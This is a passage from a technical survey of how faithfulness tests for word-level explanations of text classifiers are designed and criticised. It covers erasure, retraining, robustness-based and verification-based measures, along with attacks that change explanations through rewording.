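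The tests can also disagree about which explanation is best. Chan and colleagues scored four explanations of one prediction, for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked last on sufficiency but first on the fraction of words deleted before the prediction flipped, while leave-one-out ranked the opposite way on both.

To choose between the tests, Chan and colleagues measured how often each one rated an explainer's scores above random scores for the same text. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and needed relatively few runs of the classifier, while the two flip measures did worst. This is only a modest reason to prefer the probability-based scores, because a test that can distinguish LIME's scores from random ones may still not show whether LIME is better than integrated gradients, which is what most people want to know.

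### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these tests assume that the classifier's response to a text with words deleted is informative. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave an early reason to doubt this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Most erasure tests delete the important words, but Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same.

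The questions often shrank to one or two words. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When the question was cut to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, an excellent score, even though the word alone doesn't tell a reader what is being asked. When people were given the shortened questions, their score on this task, which gives partial credit, fell from 81 to 32 out of 100.

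Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about fragments, so its confidence need not fall as words are removed. When they trained the reading model to be uncertain about such fragments, the average shortened question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. The models predate BERT, so the figures are of historical interest, but this gap in training is not specific to those models.

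Looking like nonsense to people does not by itself disqualify a fragment, because faithfulness concerns the model, and a model may really rely on "did". The more serious objection is that the fragment is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts the model was trained on. In the usual version of this objection, due to Hooker and colleagues, nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was lost or because the input was strange.

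Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version is too weak. For a single trained model, they say, removing the words is clearly what changed the prediction. They argue instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights.

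They illustrate this with a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask symbol, which stands for a hidden word. The input is then always a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in the sentiment training, so every importance score depends on a prediction that the training data did not shape. The toy classifier avoids this problem only because its definition covers inputs with missing words.

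The method of removing words also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from a model's inputs in five ways and used the loss of accuracy to gauge how much the altered inputs differed from its training data. Accuracy fell least when they either replaced the words with mask symbols or blocked the model's attention to them. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask symbols did.

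They then trained new models on normal texts together with copies from which they had removed most of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also reversed the order of two explanation methods on a task where the model judges whether the first of two sentences implies the second. Under standard training, LIME had a sufficiency of 20 percentage points, where lower is better, and Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, had 12. With the new training, LIME scored 27 and Anchors 31. An erasure test on an ordinary classifier can therefore rank explanation methods partly by how the classifier handles text it was never trained to read.

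### Erasure tests as attribution methods

A test that deletes one word and measures the fall in probability does the same calculation as leave-one-out, which is itself an explainer. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude that an erasure test measures the similarity between two attribution methods, not faithfulness. They list this as the second of several "logic traps".

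They demonstrated it on film-review sentences with a BERT classifier and three explainers that remove words in different ways. Leave-one-out deletes the word. Marg replaces it with the words that BERT considers likely in its place and averages over them. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by covering everything else with padding, a filler symbol. Ju and colleagues then scored each explainer with tests that used deletion, replacement or padding:

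| Test | Better score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion | higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Area under curve, deletion | lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| AOPC, replacement | higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Area under curve, replacement | lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| AOPC, padding | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Area under curve, padding | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

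The area under the curve, a companion to AOPC, measures the area below the same kind of plot. Each explainer ranks first when the test alters the text in the same way the explainer does. Unlike the other tests, the padding tests cover the words that an explanation ranks as unimportant, which is close to HEDGE's own procedure. Anyone with a new explainer could therefore choose a test on which it would rank first.

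Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank explainers, which may go too far. A classifier's response to a deleted word is a fact about the classifier, and an explainer that does best on a deletion test predicts the effects of deletion. The mistake is to call this faithfulness without saying which change to the text it concerns.

The results of Hase and colleagues add to the suspicion. They generated random sets of words for each text, within a limit of about 1,000 model runs, and kept the set that scored best on the test. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If the test really measures faithfulness, the easiest way to find a faithful explanation is to search for a high score, and explaining a prediction is then no different from optimizing for the test.

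### Comparing one classifier with another

Researchers have also used erasure tests to argue that one classifier is easier to explain than another. They apply the same explainer to both and compare the scores. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show how this goes wrong. They masked words in order of importance, as ranked by integrated gradients, until the prediction flipped, and calculated

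fidelity = 1 − (average fraction of words masked before the flip).

BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, detected toxic language in Wikipedia comments about equally well, scoring 90.3 and 90.7 out of 100, but their fidelity was 30.4% and 11.8%. Most of the difference in fidelity came from texts on which the prediction never flipped, which count as complete failures of the explanation. These made up 9% of the texts for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa.

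About 91% of the comments in this dataset were not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa's predictions mostly stayed the same, as they should. BERT got the better score because its predictions changed on 91% of the texts, but that means it must have classified many harmless comments as toxic once enough words were masked.

Masking words may fail to flip a prediction even where a flip would be reasonable. One film-review excerpt begins "The beautiful images and solemn words". Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%, but masking more words raised it to 95%. The text received the worst possible score even though the explainer had picked sensible words.

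Crothers and colleagues also point out that this procedure resembles an adversarial attack. A classifier correctly labelled a news item about a "recall vote" in Venezuela as world news. It changed the label to business news when an attack replaced "vote" with "election", and also when "vote" was masked. If removing a word leaves the correct label unchanged, a changed prediction is an error by the classifier, and a high fidelity score partly measures how easy the classifier is to fool.

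The same test gives high scores to texts that an attack has already altered. For BERT on film-review sentences, fidelity was 49% on ordinary texts and 88% on texts that TextFooler had changed to flip the prediction. The new prediction typically depends on a few substituted words, so masking them soon reverses it. Exceptions included RoBERTa on tweets about climate change, where three of the four attacks lowered fidelity considerably.

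Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still accept such tests for comparing explanations of the same classifier, because the classifier's odd behaviour on masked text is common to all the explainers. Even then, an explainer that itself masks words may have an advantage, which is the problem Ju and colleagues describe.

### Retraining after removal

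One response to the out-of-distribution problem is to retrain the classifier on texts with the supposedly important words removed. If those words mattered, the retrained classifier should do worse than one retrained on texts with random words removed. Hooker and colleagues proposed this method for images and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

Deleting words and retraining the model can make a correct explanation look worthless when the text is redundant. Madsen, Meade and colleagues use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." An explainer may correctly report that the model relied on "great", but after researchers mask that word, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" and do just as well. The group's version of the test, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the words, retrains the model, computes new importance scores and repeats. Once "great" is masked, a good explainer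 should identify "liked", which is then masked in the next round.

They applied it to four explainers, two kinds of network and eight datasets. No explainer was consistently best, and the ranking depended on both the network and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computation.

Retraining creates a different problem, because the test no longer examines the classifier that made the decision. Someone refused a loan wants an explanation of the model the bank used, not of ten retrained versions of it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that retraining takes a lot of computation and can leak the correct label into the altered training data.

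### Classifiers trained to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar propose teaching the classifier to handle masked text from the start, so that researchers can test the same model that people use. In each training batch, they leave half of the texts intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Hase and colleagues' earlier training covered only a few fixed shares.

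With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, the extra training did not reduce accuracy on normal texts. When every word was masked, classifiers with the extra training did about as well as a rule that always picks the most common class. Ordinary classifiers did worse than that rule, a clear sign that the input was unlike their training data. A statistical test on the network's internal values also found masked texts consistent with the training data in nearly all cases, though such a test can miss a real difference.

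They then masked words in order of importance, recalculating the scores after each step, and measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On film-review sentences, leave-one-out with signed scores reached 52%, signed integrated gradients 32% and the plain gradient 12%. Signed gradient × input scored −4%, slightly worse than random. Without the signs, leave-one-out dropped to 17%, because the procedure then masked words that opposed the prediction as well as words that supported it.

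A method that searched directly for the most damaging order of masking did best, with 56%. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar see this as a benefit, because if a model makes faithfulness easy to measure, one can search for the most faithful explanation. Ju and colleagues would presumably object that a test based on masking favors explainers based on masking. Training with masks makes the classifier's response to a mask meaningful, but it cannot show that masking is the right standard.

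This repair also requires control over training, so someone who receives a finished classifier cannot use it without changing the model. It relies on models, such as RoBERTa, that were pretrained with a mask symbol.

### Adjusting scores for the classifier

Crothers and colleagues found that erasure scores vary from one classifier to another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) attribute some of this variation to differences in the range of scores each classifier allows. For "slow but charming movie", the first toy classifier has a maximum AOPC of 0.61. The second, which gives weight only to "movie" and "film", has a maximum of 0.23, because deleting "movie" can only lower its probability from 0.73 to 0.5. The true attributions reach these maximums, so comparing unadjusted scores would favour the first classifier's explanation even though both are perfect.

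On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found average upper limits of about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. They propose rescaling:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where "lowest" and "highest" are the extreme scores that any order of deletion can produce for that classifier and text. Both true attributions in the toy case then score 1.

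The adjustment changed the ranking of classifiers much more than the ranking of explainers. On longer Yelp reviews, the sufficiency rankings before and after the adjustment correlated at 0.47 for classifiers and 0.97 for explainers, where 1 means the same order. Edin and colleagues name eleven studies that compared classifiers on unadjusted scores and may need rechecking. They suspect that flip measures have the same defect, since a classifier that relies on few words will flip after few deletions. If so, the fall from 220 deletions to 44 on medical records may partly reflect a change in the classifier rather than a better explanation.

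Finding the exact highest and lowest scores means trying every order of the words, and ten words have more than 3.6 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use an approximate search, which took about a minute for a text of a hundred words and ten minutes for one of 512 word pieces, the most that BERT accepts. Rescaling does not solve the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, because any erratic behaviour of the classifier on masked text also affects the highest and lowest scores.

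### Fluent text in place of gaps

Replacing words instead of deleting them can avoid broken sentences. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, changed LIME so that a language model replaces the hidden words with others that fit and leaves the remaining words unchanged. They generate 20 variants of each text. Half are meant to keep the predicted label, and half are meant to move the text towards a different one. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary LIME.

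A test on 150 texts measured how well LIME-LLM's scores picked out words that people had marked as important. Each result is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5. On film-review sentences, LIME-LLM scored 0.68, ordinary LIME 0.51 and integrated gradients 0.67. On sentences with grammatical errors, LIME-LLM scored 0.60 and ordinary LIME 0.26. Noise from broken text should pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it, so part of that gap probably has another cause.

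Agreement with human markings is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the classifier. Mihaila and colleagues also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which leaves out the cases where the basis for its prediction is most likely to differ from a person's reasons.

Fluent replacement words bring new evidence into the text, even when the result looks natural. Replacing "movie" with "film", for example, measures the difference between the two words rather than the contribution of "movie". This problem is likely to be worse when the language model is told to push the text towards another class, since a change in the prediction may then come mostly from what the model wrote. Hase and colleagues saw a related effect when they averaged predictions over plausible replacements, and accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best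 removal method.

### Tests in current use

Despite these criticisms, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents both flip measures as tests of faithfulness. It treats a low score on the top-word test as a sign that the word was not decisive. That does not follow, because RoBERTa kept its prediction on most of the Wikipedia comments even when every word was masked.

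*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, still lists comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the fraction of words deleted before the prediction changes, but questions whether such measures are consistent with each other. It also judges them unsuitable for explanations written in sentences, which may give reasons without naming words to delete.

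## Tests that alter only the named words until the prediction changes

Every erasure test needs a way to remove words, and the choice of method can decide which explainer scores best. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, proposed leaving the words in place and altering them slightly. If an explanation names the words that matter, a small alteration to those words alone should change the prediction, while altering only the other words should change it only if the alteration is large.

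### Two distances to a flip

A word can change slightly because a network works on its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. For a set of words *S*, the distance to a flip is

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero outside S,

where *x* now stands for the embeddings of the text, δ is the change added to them, and ‖δ‖ is the length of that change. If an explanation names the words *r*, it does well when ε(r) is low and ε(all words except r) is high. Since an attribution scores every word, Hsieh and colleagues name more and more of its top words, plot each distance against the number named, and report the area under each curve.

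Finding the exact distance is infeasible for modern networks, so the test uses a search called projected gradient descent. Each step lowers the score of the predicted class, and the search pulls the result back if it has left a fixed radius around the original. It repeats this 100 times. A binary search then shrinks the radius if the prediction changed and enlarges it if not. The result is an upper bound on the distance, because the search may have missed a closer point where the prediction changes.

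The text experiment used a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. It sorted texts from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. These are the average areas for 100 random texts:

| Explainer | Altering the named words (lower is better) | Altering the rest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 7.64 | 1.71 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.04 | 1.74 |
| SHAP | 3.34 | 1.81 |
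| Integrated gradients | 3.14 | 1.86 |
| Plain gradient | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 |

Every explainer beat the random ranking on both measures. The scores differ much less in the second column, probably because the unnamed words make up most of the text, so there are many ways to change the prediction by altering them. Greedy-AS, which ranked first, is the researchers' own explainer and is designed to choose words that score well on this test.

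On images, the plain gradient again did well and Greedy-AS again came first. On ImageNet photographs, though, SHAP and leave-one-out did worse than a random ranking when the search altered the named pixels (60.0 and 58.5, against 56.1). Handwritten digits show one reason the test can disagree with deletion. A classifier's prediction of 7 may depend on the black space at the digit's upper left, because white strokes there would make it look like a 9. A deletion test that paints pixels black leaves that space unchanged, so it cannot detect the space's importance.

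### The version for language

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, applied the first of the two measures to more language models. They call it sensitivity, which differs from Manna and Sett's "adversarial sensitivity". Their second criterion, stability, concerns explanations that change while the prediction stays the same. To measure sensitivity, they alter the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the words, use the same search to estimate the smallest change that flips the prediction each time, and report the area under the curve, where lower is better.

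They tested BERT and a BiLSTM on film-review sentences, Yelp reviews, and news items that the classifier sorts into world and business. For each dataset they explained 200 texts, half from each class, and averaged over three training runs. These are some of the results, including those for VaPGD, an explainer they built from the same kind of search:

| Explainer | BERT, film reviews: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity | BiLSTM, Yelp: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity |
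|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | 0.035 | 0.217 | 14.242 |
| Plain gradient | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.139 | 0.108 | 9.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.780 | −0.062 | 12.394 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.750 | −0.062 | 11.725 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.208 | 0.626 | 0.378 | 0.013 | 12.504 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.166 | 0.094 | 8.943 |

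The comprehensiveness and sensitivity rankings differ most for the BiLSTM on Yelp reviews. Integrated gradients had the highest comprehensiveness of the nine explainers tested on that network but the second-worst sensitivity. The plain gradient was close to the bottom on comprehensiveness but second-best on sensitivity, after VaPGD.

The sensitivity scores are comparable only within one classifier. A random ranking scores 0.853 for BERT and 5.394 for the BiLSTM on the same film-review data, but the two networks use different embeddings, so the same distance may not be equivalent in both.

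Yin and colleagues explain the disagreement using a text that contains "hate" but that the classifier labels positive. Deleting "hate" hardly affects the prediction, because the word counted against the positive label, so naming it does not improve an explanation's comprehensiveness score. Altering "hate" in the harmful direction, for example towards a more negative verb, might flip the prediction. Explainers that name it, such as VaPGD, therefore score better on sensitivity. "Slow" has the same role in "slow but charming movie". Deleting it makes the toy classifier more confident that the review is positive, but replacing it with a slightly worse word would make the prediction negative.

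### A case where every word ties

In the toy classifier, the test gives the same result for every word. Suppose the embedding of each word is a single number, its weight. The weights in "slow but charming movie" add up to +1, and the prediction becomes negative once the sum falls to 0. Lowering any one word's weight by 1 is enough: "charming" from 11 to 10, "slow" from −9 to −10, "movie" from −1 to −2, or "but" from 0 to −1.

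The same holds for longer embeddings if every weight comes from applying one vector *v* to the word's embedding *e*, so that the weight is v · e. A change δ to one embedding shifts the sum by v · δ. The most efficient change points directly against *v*, so a text with a positive sum *s* needs a change of length

s / ‖v‖

whichever word it falls on. Spread evenly over *k* words, the change has a total length of s / (√k ‖v‖), again whichever words they are. Every ranking of the words therefore gets the same area under the curve, even the correct one turned upside down. Deletion, by contrast, singles out "charming", the only word whose removal lowers the probability of "positive".

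Both results are valid because deletion measures what a word contributes by being there, while this test measures how little the word would have to change to reverse the decision. In an additive classifier, the size of that change depends only on how steeply the output responds to a change, which is the same at every position. The plain gradient does so well on sensitivity partly because, close to the original text, the distance to a flip is roughly the classifier's margin divided by the length of the gradient, so the word with the longest gradient tends to need the smallest change.

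The tie also depends on how one measures distance. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored words by how much change a classifier could provably withstand, then divided each result by the length of the word's embedding. In the one-number version of the toy classifier, that division gives 1/11 for "charming", 1/9 for "slow" and 1 for "movie", with no finite value for "but". This again ranks the words by the size of their weights, although the classifier has not changed.

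### Changes that no word can make

The altered embedding may not belong to any word. The toy vocabulary has no word with a weight of 10 or −10, so no one could make the smallest changes to "charming" and "slow" by typing a different word. With real words, replacing "movie" with "film" lowers the weight by 2 and flips the prediction, while "charming" has to fall by 11, to the weight of "but". Replacing "slow" can never flip the prediction, because no word in the vocabulary has a lower weight. The sensitivity test nevertheless treats "slow" and "movie" alike.

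Yin and colleagues illustrate the "hate" case with a more negative verb, but their search doesn't check whether such a verb lies near the point it finds. A low score therefore shows that the network is sensitive at that position, but not that a paraphrase, or any other sentence, would flip the prediction.

Shi and colleagues' results give some idea of the gap between the smallest embedding change that flips a prediction and the nearest real word that does. They tested small transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. At each position in a sentence, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance from the original word's embedding to the nearest one that flipped the prediction. They also calculated a distance within which no change to the original embedding could flip it. On ten Yelp sentences, these two distances averaged 1.005 and 0.483 for a one-layer model,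 and 1.090 and 0.072 for a three-layer model. The smallest flipping change lies between the two distances, so for the three-layer model it could be almost as large as a real word swap or less than a tenth of the size.

### Explainers built from the same search

VaPGD runs projected gradient descent on the whole text for 50 steps and scores each word by how far its embedding has moved. With one step, it reduces to the plain gradient. It had the best sensitivity on all three datasets for both networks, as one would expect, since it searches for changed predictions in much the same way as the test. Its lead over the plain gradient was often small. For BERT on film reviews, VaPGD scored 0.542 and the plain gradient 0.546, where lower is better.

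Greedy-AS resembles its test even more closely. In each round it runs the flip search on many random sets of words, uses a linear regression to estimate how much each word helps, and adds the best ones to the explanation. Ju and colleagues found the same problem in erasure tests, where each explainer scored best on the test that altered text the way it did. Hsieh and colleagues accept that it is unsurprising for their explainer to rank first on its own measure, and they offer two other kinds of evidence.

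One deletion test used the Yahoo! texts, and lower scores were better. With random word vectors in place of the deleted words, Greedy-AS came first with 1.56 and SHAP scored 2.23. With vectors of zeros, SHAP came first with 1.52 and Greedy-AS scored 4.60. SHAP also used zeros to represent missing words, so it did best when the test matched its own procedure. This is good evidence that the results of deletion tests depend on what replaces the deleted words, but weaker evidence that Greedy-AS is more faithful.

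In the other study, 30 people with a computer science background marked the most relevant words in 30 texts. Greedy-AS's selections matched theirs best overall, with an average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the plain gradient and 0.61 for integrated gradients. Hsieh and colleagues treat this as support because they assume people can pick the words responsible for the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg reject that assumption, and without it the study measures plausibility.

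### The case against deleting words

Yin and colleagues argue that small alterations preserve sentence structure and the interactions between words, which deletion can destroy. In one of their examples, "not" and "hold" together make a sentence negative. Both words are important under sensitivity, but "hold" ranks below "will" under comprehensiveness.

Their strongest evidence comes from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Deleting the words that explainers named left the parser's output between 79% and 82% similar to the original, while altering those words' embeddings left it 95% or 96% similar. Deletion is therefore a poor way to test an explanation of one grammatical decision, because it also changes much of the parser's analysis of the rest of the sentence.

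A further experiment by Yin and colleagues is less convincing. They took the four top-ranked words in each of 50 texts and swapped them one by one for random words from the same text. Sensitivity reflected the order of importance better than comprehensiveness did. But they assessed comprehensiveness with LIME's top words and sensitivity with VaPGD's, so the difference may come from the explainers.

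*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives independent reasons to distrust deletion. In one example from a network that detects security flaws in computer code, deleting the 20% of words that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered the prediction score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. A detector flagged 64% of small colour photographs with deleted parts as out-of-distribution, compared with 10% of the originals. The problem was milder for text. On film reviews, several explainers did better than the others in the deletion test, and He and colleagues saw random selection outperform the explainers mainly on images and more complex security data.

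Altered embeddings may have the same problem. A point between word embeddings is also an input the classifier was not trained on, and the search looks for points where the classifier's behaviour changes. The alteration is small, which is an advantage over removing half the words in a sentence, but that doesn't guarantee that the response is typical of the model.

### What verified bounds add

Projected gradient descent can fail to find a flip that exists. Verification methods avoid this by calculating limits on the network's output that hold for every change within a given radius. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, used them to build an explainer called EVA. For a set *B* of allowed changes, they compute

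A(B) = max over other classes c′ of [upper limit of c′ − lower limit of c],

where *c* is the predicted class and the limits apply to the class scores. If A(B) is zero or less, no change in *B* can flip the prediction. The importance of a feature is the fall in A(B) when that feature has to stay fixed.

Suppose each word's contribution to the sum in the toy sentence can change by up to 0.3. Together the four words can lower the sum by 1.2, from +1 to −0.2, so A(B) is 0.2 and a flip is possible. With "charming" fixed, the sum can fall only to +0.1, so A(B) is −0.1 and a flip is impossible. Every word, including "charming", has an importance of 0.3. Verification makes the answer certain, but the answer still describes how the classifier responds to small changes.

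On handwritten digits, EVA beat eight other explainers on deletion and was about 260 times faster than Greedy-AS. Greedy-AS scored better on Hsieh and colleagues' measure for named features, at 0.061 against 0.069, where lower is better. Fel and colleagues attribute this to Greedy-AS and the test both using projected gradient descent. EVA's guarantee covers each limit but not the importance score, which is the difference between two limits that may overshoot by different amounts. The version for large networks has no such guarantee because it estimates part of the calculation from random samples. All the experiments were on images.

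For text, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, set a yes-or-no requirement that the named words, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction however the other words change within set limits. They look for the smallest set of words that meets it. The requirement resembles Hsieh and colleagues' second measure but came from separate work on explanations that logically imply the prediction. Around each word they draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, so the guarantee covers every combination of those neighbours as well as the points between them. If the box for "movie" in the toy sentence includes "film", any guaranteed explanation has to name "movie", because changing it to "film" flips the prediction even when the other three words are fixed. Under this requirement, the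 movie–film flip does count against an explanation that names only "charming".

The guarantee is strict. On film-review sentences, explanations from Anchors preserved a simple network's prediction in an average of 99.6% of random variations, but only 12.5% of the explanations met the guarantee. For a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, none did. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchors was not designed to give such guarantees. These figures do not measure how often explanations fail on paraphrases, because a failure may come from a point in the box that matches no word, and neighbouring words need not be synonyms.

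Model size remains the main obstacle to verification. Yin and colleagues also built an explainer from verified bounds, but they could run it only on the BiLSTM because it did not scale to BERT. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still tests transformers with at most six layers, changing one word at a time.

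## Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

In the tests described so far, researchers change the text and check whether the prediction changes. An explanation attack instead searches for a small change to the text that alters the explanation but not the predicted class. People who run these attacks usually conclude that the explainer is unreliable. That follows only if the classifier processed both versions the same way, and the predicted class alone cannot show that it did.

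### Attacks that reword the text

*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) points out that attacks on LIME mostly follow the same procedure as TextFooler, except that the goal is to change the explanation instead of the predicted class.

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, attacked integrated gradients and LIME. Their program ranks words by leave-one-out, tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each, discards any that change the predicted class, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. They measured this change by the ordinary distance between the two lists of scores and by the shift in the "location of mass", the average position of the words weighted by their scores. When some scores are negative, this average can fall outside the sentence.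 For example, in a four-word sentence with scores of −9, 0, +11 and −1, it is at position 19, counting from 0.

These are the average rank correlations between the original and new explanations for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences. The attack used the ordinary distance, and the random version chose among the permitted rewordings by chance:

| Share of words replaced | Integrated gradients, attack | Integrated gradients, random | LIME, attack | LIME, random |
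|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

When up to 10% of the words are replaced, random rewording lowers the correlation from 1 by more than half as much as the attack does. The attack lowers it further, but explanations already vary a good deal between ordinary rewordings.

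*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) reports a broader test, with five datasets, six kinds of network and three explainers: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and attention weights. Its program, TextExplanationFooler, first tries to replace the words whose masking most changes the explanation. It beat random substitution in every combination tested. In one film review it replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The correlation between the integrated-gradients scores before and after the replacements was only 0.18, although the classifier's confidence stayed at 0.99. In a news item the correlation fell to −0.07 while confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the attack had changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", which is not a paraphrase.

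Ivankay and colleagues also collected the most frequent replacements and applied them to new texts without using the classifier. This still lowered the correlations. On one set of film reviews, the most frequent replacement for both "movie" and "film" was "cinematographic", which would turn the toy sentence into "slow but charming cinematographic". As with TextFooler, the results overstate how often explanations change under real paraphrases.

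### How much LIME changes by itself

LIME's explanations depend on a random sample of altered texts, so they can change even when the input does not. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) first measured this variation by using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples and comparing each explanation with the one from the default setting of 5,000. Similarity fell by an average of 16% to 28.5%, depending on the dataset, with the largest drop for long film reviews. Sinha and colleagues had used only 500 samples, which Burger and colleagues say greatly exaggerates LIME's instability.

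They also objected that the earlier attack could replace the highest-ranked words, because a good explanation should change when the word that mattered most is removed. Their own attack, XAIFooler, leaves the top-ranked words alone and usually replaces at most 10% of the words, or three words if that is more. In one example, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a patient's description of a rash and joint pain. The word "joint" dropped from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking, while the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

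For BERT on long film reviews, 83% of LIME's top five words stayed in the top five when only LIME's random sample changed. Random rewording lowered this to 80%, and XAIFooler to 72%. On texts averaging 11 words, the figures for the top two words were 87% with resampling alone, 75% with random rewording and 71% with XAIFooler. So XAIFooler changes LIME's top words more than resampling alone does, though on the short texts random rewording accounts for most of the drop.

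Some of the changes are also reasonable. In a hateful tweet that already contained "thinking", XAIFooler replaced "think" with a second "thinking", and that word rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. LIME hides all copies of a word at once, so its score for "thinking" now covered two positions, and a higher score is not obviously a mistake.

### The assumption behind the attacks

Ivankay and colleagues state the usual inference outright. Two texts have nearly the same meaning and get the same class, so a faithful explanation should be nearly the same for both, and one that changes considerably is not faithful. They rely on the assumption, described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. (Manna and Sett infer changed reasoning from a changed class, which is a separate step.)

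Ju and colleagues call this inference the third of their logic traps, because the classifier's reasoning may have changed. People handle two paraphrases in much the same way, but neural networks often don't, as ordinary adversarial examples show. Requiring the predicted class to stay the same does little to rule out a change in reasoning, because a two-class model that reasoned at random would still give both texts the same class half the time.

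A third toy classifier checks the noun first. If the noun is "movie", it adds up the original weights. If the noun is "film", it ignores every other word and returns a score of +1. "Slow but charming movie" and "slow but charming film" both score +1, so the classifier calls both positive with probability 0.73. A faithful explanation would give "charming" a high score in the first text and zero in the second. An explanation attack would find this pair and count the difference against the explainer.

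Ivankay and colleagues found that rewordings chosen to disturb one explainer on one network also disturbed other explainers and other networks, though less. We would expect this if the rewordings changed how networks process the text, but it could also happen if the explainers shared a weakness.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They average the similarity of SHAP scores across pairs of texts with the same label, then repeat the calculation on paraphrased inputs. They take a low average to suggest that the model reasons inconsistently, but admit that the measure also picks up noise from the explainer. A model that handled two positive reviews sensibly could also score low, because the reviews may praise quite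 different things.

### A classifier that reveals which words it used

To show that reasoning can change in this way, Ju and colleagues needed evidence that did not come from an explainer, so they built a classifier in two stages. The first stage reads the whole sentence and selects about 20% of its words. The second stage predicts the class using only those words. The classifier was 85.6% accurate on film-review sentences.

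They then attacked it using TextFooler's substitutions and its usual similarity limits. They searched for the rewording that kept the predicted class but whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. A synonym was treated as the word it replaced, so a substitution did not by itself count as a difference.

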